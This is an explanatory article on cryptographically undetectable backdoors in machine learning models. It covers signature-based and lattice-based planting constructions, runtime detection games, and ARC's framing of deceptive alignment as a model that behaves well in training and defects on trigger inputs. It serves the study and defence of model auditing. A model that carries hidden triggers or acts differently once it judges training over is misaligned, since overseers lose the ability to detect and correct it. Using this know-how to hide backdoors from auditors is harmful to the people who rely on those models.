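# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what they imply for auditing AI models

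## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a modification that makes the model behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger, and normally on almost all others. For years, researchers published ways to hide backdoors and ways to find them, but neither side could prove that its methods would work against the other's next one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined "undetectable" mathematically and proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that meets the definition. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, then asked whether a defender can at least recognise the trigger when someone uses it. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does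 theoretical research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, and studied backdoors because they were worried about AI systems that behave well only during training.

### The bank and its loan classifier

The 2022 paper opens with a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and answers yes or no. Before relying on it, the bank runs the usual check of measuring its accuracy on applications that weren't used in training, and the classifier does well. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few bits, say in the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have refused.

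The bank's check misses the backdoor because it measures average accuracy on typical applications, which barely changes if the model misbehaves only on extremely rare inputs. Suppose a fraction $p$ of ordinary applications contain the trigger by accident. A random sample of $k$ applications then includes at least one of them with probability at most $kp$. With $p = 2^{-100}$ and a million test cases, that probability is less than $10^{-24}$. Testing more applications from the same population won't help. The bank could instead alter digits and watch for changed answers, but without knowing the pattern it would be guessing among an astronomical number of combinations.

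A cleverer test might still work, such as one that examines the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Ruling out every such test requires first defining what a test is and what it would mean for all of them to fail.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor with three algorithms. The data come from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and the classifier outputs either $+1$ or $-1$.

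- $h \leftarrow \mathrm{Train}(\mathcal D, n)$. This is the honest training procedure. It draws labelled examples from $\mathcal D$ and returns a classifier $h$.
- $(\tilde h, bk) \leftarrow \mathrm{Backdoor}(\mathcal D, n)$. This is the dishonest one. It returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key $bk$, which the trainer keeps.
- $x' = \mathrm{Activate}(x, bk)$. Given an input $x$ and the key, this returns a nearby input on which the answer flips: $\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \gamma$ and $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$, where $\gamma$ is the largest change allowed.

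A variant covers models that return a score between $-1$ and $1$. In this variant, the key holder also chooses which extreme the score moves to. This is closer to what Snoogle needs, because its customers want only approvals.

Nothing so far hides the backdoor. The hiding comes from one further condition: $h$ and $\tilde h$ must be computationally indistinguishable. For every data distribution and every efficient algorithm $A$,

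$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

$A$ represents an auditor who receives a single model, without the key, and outputs 1 for "suspicious". The condition requires the auditor to output 1 about equally often whichever procedure produced the model. "Efficient" means polynomial-time, so the auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. The number $n$ is the security parameter, which the trainer can increase to make the backdoor harder to find. A quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. An efficient auditor can't turn a negligible advantage into a non-negligible one by repeating a test, because a polynomial number of repetitions multiplies the advantage by at most a polynomial.

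Undetectability implies that the bank's first check fails. If $\tilde h$ were noticeably less accurate than $h$, measuring accuracy would tell them apart, so an undetectable backdoor must leave accuracy almost unchanged, and its triggers must be vanishingly rare in $\mathcal D$. The guarantee concerns what happens as $n$ grows, so it does not directly give the number of hours an auditor would need for a single model of fixed size.

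*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires indistinguishability against auditors with unlimited computing power. The two distributions over models must be close in total variation distance, which bounds the advantage of any test, however slow. This isn't simply a stronger version of the 2022 condition, because the distance in the paper's construction shrinks towards zero as the models grow but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The paper also gives a fast test that achieves a small advantage of about that size.

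All of these definitions compare two training procedures, so a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular Train. For example, a bank that ordered a simple model with a dozen weights would immediately notice a large extra circuit, however clever the circuit was. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 white-box results have a natural null hypothesis because they concern single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. An auditor who doesn't know what honest training would have produced has no baseline to compare the model with.

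The choice of Train matters most when obfuscation is involved. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but its code no longer reveals how. The relevant kind here is indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers know how to build it under well-studied assumptions, though the constructions are far too slow for practical use.

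In 2021, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon used obfuscation to make a model that is right on its training data and wrong nearly everywhere else, yet looks like one that generalises well. Goldwasser and colleagues deny that this counts as undetectable in their sense, because no natural training algorithm outputs an obfuscated program. Bogdanov and colleagues raise a similar complaint about a later construction by Kalavasis and colleagues, in which even the honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits. Both objections are about whether anyone would train models that way, which the definition doesn't cover, rather than about mistakes in the proofs.

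### Proofs that rest on assumptions

Checking every possible auditor individually is impossible, so the proofs use reduction. They assume that some efficient auditor $A$ can tell honest models from backdoored ones, then show how to use $A$ to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. In the main white-box proof, the problem is to tell ordinary random numbers from random numbers with a faint hidden pattern. Given a batch of numbers that could be either kind, anyone could train a model using them as its source of randomness and then run $A$ on the model. The output of $A$ would show which kind they were. If the problem is hard, no such $A$ can exist.

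The strength of this guarantee depends on which problem is assumed to be hard. The black-box backdoor of 2022 needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and their existence is about as weak an assumption as cryptography has. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that these backdoors are therefore possible as long as any kind of cryptography is.

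The main white-box construction needs a more specific assumption, about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made of all the whole-number combinations of a set of basis vectors, and finding short vectors in one appears to be very difficult. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two standard short-vector problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, including quantum ones. The problem only has to be hard in the worst case, meaning that each algorithm may succeed on many lattices as long as it fails on some. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, explain that this inspires confidence because an algorithm that broke the randomly generated instances used in cryptography would also solve the hardest instances of the underlying lattice problem.

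Still, no one has proved that one-way functions exist or that lattice problems are hard. The evidence for these assumptions is mostly a long record of failed attacks, and a new attack could succeed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

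*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers of results that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found. One gives a new quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards, which would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography. A review panel of cryptographers saw no new attack for conventional computers, and no quantum improvement against lattices with less internal structure than the standards use. The 2022 backdoor relies on the assumption that certain problems are hard for arbitrary lattices, which looks unaffected by these results. A fast algorithm for finding short lattice vectors would break that assumption, but the black-box backdoor would survive as long as any one-way function did.

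### What the auditor has to work with

The condition above does not specify what access $A$ has to the model. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by querying the model and reading its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with the model's full description, including its weights. (These terms describe the auditor's access, though elsewhere in the security literature they often describe the attacker's.) White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because an auditor with the weights can run every query-based test and many others. The bank's original accuracy check is weaker than either kind of test. Goldwasser and colleagues define a separate notion, statistic-access undetectability, for auditors who see only averages such as accuracy.

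Black-box and white-box undetectability differ widely in practice. A black-box undetectable backdoor may be obvious to anyone who opens the file. Kim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the trigger check might be a separate piece of Python code attached to the network. That would be enough to fool a bank with no machine learning staff that hands over its data, accepts whatever model it gets back and tests it only by running it. A bank that prescribes the architecture and training procedure and then inspects the weights wants white-box assurance, and a backdoor would have to be hidden in the weights themselves to escape that inspection.

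Auditors also differ in whether they have a suspect input. Static detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor without such an input. Runtime detection means deciding whether a particular input triggers a backdoor. The 2022 definition covers only static detection, since $A$ gets only a model. But suppose the bank has been using its classifier for a year when an application comes in for $20,013.47. Even if the bank can't tell whether the classifier has a backdoor, it may be able to tell whether the classifier handles this application oddly, because an attacker has to reveal a triggering input to use a backdoor.

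Christiano and colleagues chose to study runtime detection because the 2022 results had already ruled out static detection in general. They point out that runtime detection is enough wherever the attacker gets only one chance to tamper with the model, since the defender can then check each input as it arrives. They model the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender who has full white-box access. Whether the defender has white-box or black-box access is therefore a separate question from whether detection is static or runtime, and a result about one combination does not automatically apply to another.

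### Planted triggers and ordinary adversarial examples

Backdoors may remind some readers of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Ordinary classifiers have many of them, and geometry partly explains why. In $d$ dimensions, a random input very probably lies within a distance of order $\sqrt d$ of the boundary between a classifier's two answers, unless the classifier gives nearly every input the same answer. These weak spots arise without anyone planting them, and anyone with access to the model can search for them.

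Activate also produces adversarial examples, since $x'$ is close to $x$ but gets the opposite answer. Christiano and colleagues explain that someone looking for an adversarial example holds the model fixed and searches for a similar input, while someone planting a backdoor searches for a similar model. A backdoor can therefore exist where natural adversarial examples do not. Suppose a training procedure that always returns perfectly robust classifiers has an undetectable backdoor. Then there are classifiers that no efficient test can tell from the robust ones, even though every input to them has an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to certifying that a given classifier is robust.

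A trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that the training algorithm uses, and can still prove to the client that the prescribed algorithm ran on the prescribed data. The changes to the input that trigger the backdoor can also be much smaller than $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Their size is about $d^{\varepsilon}$, for a small $\varepsilon$ that the trainer chooses. With 10,000 dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is 100 and $d^{0.1}$ is about 2.5.

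Their remaining point is that anyone can look for natural adversarial examples, while backdoored inputs require the key. This needs a qualification, because the definition of undetectability doesn't prevent an outsider from finding equally good adversarial examples without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the lattice-based construction of 2022, an outsider can efficiently do better than someone using the key. The backdoor is still just as hard to detect, but being undetectable and giving its owner a special power are separate properties, and proving one doesn't prove the other. Bogdanov and colleagues' own definition requires both, and it measures a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key achieves with the best that any efficient outsider can do.

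### Deceptive alignment

ARC is interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, which involves no malicious trainer like Snoogle. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training for strategic reasons and badly when it sees signs that training is over. Such a system would work out what its training rewards and act accordingly, so it could look as good on the training data as a fully cooperative system. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses the name "defection triggers" for inputs containing clues that training has ended, and matches backdoors to deceptive alignment as follows.

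| Deceptive alignment | Backdoors |
|---|---|
| Model that stays cooperative ("robustly aligned") | Original model |
| Deceptively aligned model | Backdoored model |
| Sign that training is over ("defection trigger") | Trigger |

On this reading, deceptive alignment is a special kind of backdoor, in which two models act alike on nearly all the inputs they meet in training but very differently on a few inputs they don't. Static detection then means determining whether a given model is deceptively aligned, and runtime detection (which ARC's post calls "dynamic") means determining whether the current input would trigger the different behavior. Deceptive alignment has no attacker, because it would arise from ordinary training without anyone intending it, so ARC treats the training process itself as the adversary.

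## How undetectable backdoors are planted

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) give two main constructions. One adds a backdoor to any finished classifier and hides it from auditors who can only run the model. The other works for a narrow family of networks but hides the backdoor even from auditors who read every weight. The two constructions are separate, and the researchers leave open whether a natural training method allows a single backdoor with the advantages of both.

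### A checksum that almost never holds

The first construction starts from a version without cryptography. Take a classifier $N$ whose input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The attacker divides the $d$ positions into $n$ blocks and picks a secret random bit for each block. A block passes if it has an odd number of non-negative entries and its bit is 1, or an even number and its bit is 0. The checksum holds only when every block passes. The attacker also chooses one position, $x_{\text{out}}$, to carry the desired answer. The new network outputs the sign of $x_{\text{out}}$ when the checksum holds and $N(x)$ when it fails.

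If the secret bits are chosen at random, any given input passes each block with probability 1/2 and all $n$ blocks with probability $2^{-n}$. But someone who knows the bits can make any input pass. They set the sign of $x_{\text{out}}$ to the answer they want, then flip the sign of one other number in each block that fails. This takes at most $n+1$ sign changes and doesn't change any number's magnitude.

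For example, suppose an input has 12 numbers in three blocks, and the last number is $x_{\text{out}}$.

| Block | Numbers | Non-negative | Secret bit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, −1.2, 0.9, 0.3 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.8, −0.1, −2.0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1.1, 0.6, −0.7, −0.2 | 2 | 1 | No |

The attacker wants the answer $+1$, so they change the last number from −0.2 to 0.2. That also raises the third block's count to 3, so the block now passes. They then change −0.1 to 0.1 in the second block, which raises its count to 2. With these two sign changes, all three blocks pass and the network outputs $+1$.

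Three blocks would make a poor backdoor, because about one ordinary input in eight would set it off by accident. With $n = 128$, that probability falls to about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, while the attacker needs to change the signs of at most 129 numbers, about 0.26% of an input with 50,000 numbers. An auditor who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have less than one chance in $10^{20}$ of setting off the backdoor.

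The checksum has two weaknesses. The secret bits are part of the network's description, so anyone who reads that description can use the backdoor. And someone who collects enough triggered inputs can work out the conditions without reading the network.

### Signatures in place of the checksum

A digital signature scheme fixes the problem of copying. It uses a secret signing key to sign messages and a public verification key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, even when given signatures on many other messages of its choice. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function.

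The attacker treats each input as three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$. Nearly all the content is in $w$, $y$ is a single bit, and $\sigma$ is a block of $n$ bits in places that hardly matter, such as the low-order digits of a loan application. If $h$ is the original model, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

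To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$ to the answer they want, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. At most $n+1$ bits change. The signing key is the backdoor key, and the network contains only the verification key.

The proof of black-box undetectability relies on the security of the signature scheme. The original and backdoored models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so an auditor who can tell them apart through queries must submit an input that has one. A forger could then run that auditor, pick one of its queries at random and have a reasonable chance of obtaining a valid signature, which contradicts the scheme's security. The argument applies to any training procedure, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

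The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Suppose a customer buys an approved application from Snoogle and tries to put a friend's name on it. The name is part of $w$, so the old signature no longer matches, and the customer can't make a valid one for the changed application.

Formally, a backdoor is non-replicable if an observer who can request triggered inputs is no better at finding new adversarial examples than someone who has only the model. The definition is comparative because the model may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone could find. To prove that their backdoor meets it, Goldwasser and colleagues show how the person with only the model can simulate the observer's situation. That person generates a new pair of keys, replaces the model's verification key with the new one, and uses the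 new signing key to answer the observer's requests. Any new adversarial example the observer then finds can't depend on a fresh signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must be an ordinary one that also works on the original model.

Someone who reads the network can still see that it checks signatures, which a loan classifier has no need to do. They can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, though, because signature schemes are designed to stay secure when the verification key is public. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a way to make the verifier look more natural. They use a lattice-based signature scheme whose check fits in a four-layer network, so it can run alongside a deep classifier without adding layers. They could not prove that this version is white-box undetectable.

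### Hiding the key in random features

The white-box construction doesn't add a circuit to the network. It applies to a training method called Random Fourier Features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces classifiers of the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The trainer draws the entries of each $g_i$ from a standard normal distribution, draws each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and never adjusts either. The training data affect only the weights $w_i$, which combine the $m$ cosines, or "features", into an answer.

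The backdoor exploits the fact that $\cos(2\pi t)$ changes sign when $t$ increases by a half. Suppose there is a secret vector $s$ such that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is a whole number plus a half for every $i$. Adding $s$ to the input gives

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\bigr)=-\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr).$$

For instance, if $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i=0.1$, the feature is about 0.81. If $\langle g_i,s\rangle=3.5$, adding $s$ to $x$ raises the sum from 0.1 to 3.6 and changes the feature to about −0.81. When every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever the weights are. The backdoor therefore still works even if the client requires the weights to be chosen by a method designed to resist adversarial examples.

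In practice the inner products are only very close to half-integers. The resulting errors matter only if the weighted sum was already almost zero, and the proof assumes that training avoids such narrow margins.

The attacker still needs vectors $g_i$ that have this property but look like ordinary normal vectors. They come from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Someone trying to solve it receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a vector of $d$ standard normal numbers. In one case each $z$ is uniformly random between 0 and 1. In the other,

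$$z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $u$ is a secret direction of length 1, $\gamma$ is a scale of at least $2\sqrt d$, $e$ is a little normal noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to say which case it is.

The attacker sets the $g_i$ to vectors $y$ for which $z$ is about 1/2, and keeps $s=\gamma u$ as the backdoor key. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $u$, and researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are $1/\gamma$ apart, which is at most 0.05 when $d = 100$. The vectors are exactly normally distributed in every direction perpendicular to $u$, and their overall spread along $u$ is almost normal too. Earlier detection methods that search for directions with unusual spread therefore find nothing.

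The kind of reduction described earlier shows that an auditor who could tell honest networks from backdoored ones could also tell ordinary normal vectors from pancake vectors. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that telling these vectors apart efficiently would give a fast quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice. The argument holds even if the auditor sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers, because the attacker changes only how those numbers are drawn.

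The key described so far has length $2\sqrt d$, which is no smaller than the changes that produce natural adversarial examples. To shrink it, Goldwasser and colleagues plant the pancakes in only $d^{1/c}$ randomly chosen coordinates, where the attacker chooses the whole number $c$, and fill the others with numbers drawn from an ordinary normal distribution. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $c = 2$, the key changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. With $c = 4$, it changes 10 coordinates and has length about 6.

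This also shrinks the lattice problem behind the guarantee, from 10,000 dimensions to 100 or 10. The smaller problem does not affect a proof about what happens as $d$ grows without limit, but it weakens the guarantee for a network of fixed size.

### A second version with ReLUs

Goldwasser and colleagues use the same approach for networks with ReLUs, the common units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The honest network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$ for many random normal vectors $g_i$, averages the results and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with slightly more spread in one secret direction $\nu$, which has only a few nonzero coordinates. Adding a multiple of $\nu$ to an input makes the values $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ more spread out. Since ReLUs set the negative values to zero, the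 average rises past the threshold. This backdoor can only turn a no into a yes, which is the change Snoogle's customers want.

Detecting the extra spread is a form of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Its presumed difficulty rests on the planted clique conjecture, the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network of $n$ people from one in which someone has hidden a group of far fewer than $\sqrt n$ people who all know each other.

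### What the key is worth

The white-box results apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose random features stay fixed during training, whereas developers usually train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept for this reason.

The key is also easy to steal. Triggering the random-feature backdoor means adding the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key. Snoogle's first customer could do this and then sell the same service to others.

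An outsider may not need to steal the key to this backdoor, because an efficient algorithm can find better changes without it. The backdoor scores below 1 on Bogdanov and colleagues' measure of strength, where 1 means the key gives no advantage. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that an attack exists, but don't give its details. The profile-cleaning business looks much less attractive if customers can find better changes themselves.

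The ReLU version has a similar weakness. Adding a long enough vector in almost any direction raises the average of the features, even in a network without a backdoor. The construction's formulas imply that the key reduces the length needed by a factor of at most about 1.4.

### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

To get a backdoor with provable strength in deeper networks, Bogdanov and colleagues changed what the backdoor does. In the 2022 constructions, a small change to the input reverses the output. The backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues instead uses a key that changes every number in the input by one, yet the network maps the original and changed inputs to unusually close outputs. Such pairs could produce false matches in a system that recognises things by comparing outputs.

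Their theorem requires three things of the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random normal matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so nearby points can't end up very far apart and distant points can't end up very close together.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

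The trainer picks a random vector $z$ whose $n$ entries are each $+1$ or $-1$. They then draw each row of $A$ from the normal distribution, conditioned on its inner product with $z$ being almost zero. This makes $Az$ tiny, so $A(x+z)$ is almost equal to $Ax$, and the later layers keep the two outputs close. The later layers can't create such a pair of inputs themselves, so an outsider who found any comparable pair would have found it in the first layer. That would require solving a problem as hard as finding short vectors in worst-case lattices.

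A random matrix already has many vectors that satisfy the condition on $z$, so planting one need not leave obvious traces in $A$. There are $2^n$ possible choices of $z$, and each must satisfy $m$ conditions. Some are likely to succeed as long as the conditions allow inner products of about $2^{-n/m}$ times their usual size. Planting produces each matrix with probability proportional to its normal probability times the number of vectors that work for it. If that number were the same for every matrix, planting would not change the distribution of $A$.

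Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little from one matrix to another. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is therefore at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The strength grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

Honestly trained networks of this kind must therefore contain such input pairs too. The backdoor gives the trainer knowledge of a weakness that was there anyway, so an auditor could not detect tampering by proving that these pairs exist. The paper also suggests a benign use, in which a developer proves that they trained a model by revealing a $z$ that nobody else could have found.

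The fast test mentioned earlier sums the squares of the entries of $A$. Planting the backdoor removes nearly all of each row's component along $z$, which lowers the expected total from $mn$ to about $mn-m$. The total naturally varies by about $\sqrt{2mn}$, so the difference is hard to detect when $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

The paper's demonstration uses a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. For this network, $m = 256$ and $n = 784$, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, and the sum of squares alone would let an auditor guess correctly about 58% of the time. The paper leaves the exact distance for particular network sizes to future work.

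The demonstration shows that a network can meet the three requirements and still learn. Since the second requirement rules out a final layer that reduces everything to ten categories, the network describes each picture with a longer list of numbers. A simple classifier using those lists reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Applying the key to a picture of an ankle boot produced a new picture whose list was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

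In a separate test on single random layers with 100 inputs, the planted vector gave $Az$ a length of a few times $10^{-10}$, while the best results from three search algorithms had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. This suggests a strength of around a billion, but the planted values were far smaller than the theorem allows, so the statistical guarantee does not apply. Bogdanov and colleagues think such backdoors may still be computationally undetectable, but they have not proved it.

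### Obfuscated networks and newer models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) combines white-box undetectability with non-replicability for networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release. It extends the approach to language models under an additional assumption about hiding information in text. For pre-trained image classifiers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a computational undetectability result that relies on sparse PCA.

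### Whether the assumptions still hold

The random-feature backdoor and the deep-network backdoor both rely on problems about arbitrary lattices. The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 undermines neither, because it exploits extra algebraic structure that arbitrary lattices lack. This structure makes lattice encryption more efficient but may give attackers more to work with. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, predicts that researchers will soon improve the attack. It also treats Anthropic's other findings as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems using lattices without this structure are secure. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports no public record, as of December 5, of anyone breaking encryption in practical use.

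The sparse PCA assumption has weaker support because it rests on the planted clique conjecture, which is about typical random graphs and so lacks the worst-case support that lattice problems have. Anthropic's four papers concern lattices and do not affect the sparse PCA assumption. Researchers were still building on it in 2026, as the work on image classifiers shows.

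## Catching a backdoor in use, or removing it without finding it

An auditor who has only the model cannot detect the backdoors constructed in 2022. A defender can still try to recognise a trigger when it arrives, or skip detection and process every input so that triggers don't work.

### The runtime detection game

Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions that take $n$-bit strings and output 0 or 1. Both players know the class $\mathcal F$ that the functions come from, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and the attacker also knows the defender's strategy.

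1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender must say which.

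The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal D$, labelled by that same function. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The random trigger is the least realistic part of the game, since Snoogle would choose its own. But ARC explains that if the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible in general. The attacker could take any two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input where they differ as the trigger, and nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

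The order of the moves also matters. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else, and inputs are uniformly random. If the attacker saw $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they could make $x^*$ the special input of $f$ and give $f^*$ a different, random one. The two functions would differ on only two inputs. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with a random special input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

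Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to $f$ first. The trigger $x^*$ is then almost certainly not the special input of $f$, so $f(x^*)=0$. The attacker then has to choose the function whose special input is $x^*$, because it is the only one in the class that outputs 1 there. The defender can win almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the output is 1.

### A defender with unlimited time

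With no limit on computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. For example, rules of the form "approve any income above $t$" have VC dimension 1. Any single income can be approved or refused by choosing $t$, but no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher.

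Theorem 4.1 of the paper, in the version published at the ITCS 2025 conference, gives upper and lower bounds on how well the defender can do. Apart from the 1/2 that guessing always achieves,

$$1-15d\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{best winning probability}\;\le\;1-\frac{(d-1)\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With $d=1000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. With $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, no strategy wins more than about 50.05% of the time.

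To achieve the lower bound, the defender tries to work out what $f$ would have output on the suspect input. They draw a batch of examples labelled by the function they received and use the batch to predict that output. They repeat this with fresh batches and take a majority vote. If the vote differs from the received function's output on the suspect input, they flag the input.

Larger batches give better predictions but are more likely to include inputs where $f^*$ differs from $f$. In the example with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, each batch has 200,000 examples and at most a 20% chance of including any such input. A batch without one has exactly the labels $f$ would give. Using such a batch, a prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an error rate of at most 0.5% on random inputs. Voting over many batches keeps the contaminated ones in the minority. The defender raises a false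 alarm at most 1% of the time and misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time. These error rates average to about 1.5%, which gives the 98.5% above.

The upper bound comes from an attacker who uses $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives $d-1$ of these inputs probability $\varepsilon$ each and the last one the remaining probability. The attacker then labels the rare inputs at random and, if the trigger is one of them, flips its label. Random labels still look random after one is flipped, so the defender can only guess whenever a rare input comes up.

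For neural networks, ARC notes that the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. If the VC dimension were a billion, the theorem would guarantee better odds than guessing only when the two models disagreed on fewer than about one input in 30 billion. ARC adds that these bounds are known to be very pessimistic for neural networks, and that the defence improves wherever learning works better than the theory predicts.

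### A defender who has to be efficient

The prediction method takes exponential time, so an efficient defender needs something faster. A class of functions is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation to it. The user can make the accuracy and the probability of success as high as they like, but the algorithm then takes longer. Every such class is also efficiently defendable for small enough $\varepsilon$ (Corollary 5.2), because the learning algorithm can replace the slow predictor.

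The converse is false, at least when programs can consult a random oracle, an idealised source that gives a random but fixed answer to every question. Theorem 5.3 uses $2^n$ functions, each of which gets its outputs from different questions to the oracle. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose and the defender can accept every input. In a less trivial version, each function can override its output on one input. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the suspect input is the one with the override. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would give a similar example without an oracle.

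Theorem 5.5 proves that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can compute anything a reasonably sized program can. The attack uses a pseudorandom function $C_K$, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key $K$. The function is also puncturable, so the attacker can make a modified key that gives the right output everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing about the output there.

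The original function $f$ is an obfuscated copy of $C_K$. After seeing $x^*$, the attacker writes a program that uses the punctured key on every other input and has the wrong answer, $1-C_K(x^*)$, written into it for $x^*$. Obfuscating this program gives $f^*$, which differs from $f$ on a single input. The proof also uses $\tilde f$, an obfuscated program that is built like $f^*$ but has the correct answer written in. It then links what the defender might see in a chain:

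$$(f,x)\;\equiv\;(f,x^*)\;\approx\;(\tilde f,x^*)\;\approx\;(f^*,x^*).$$

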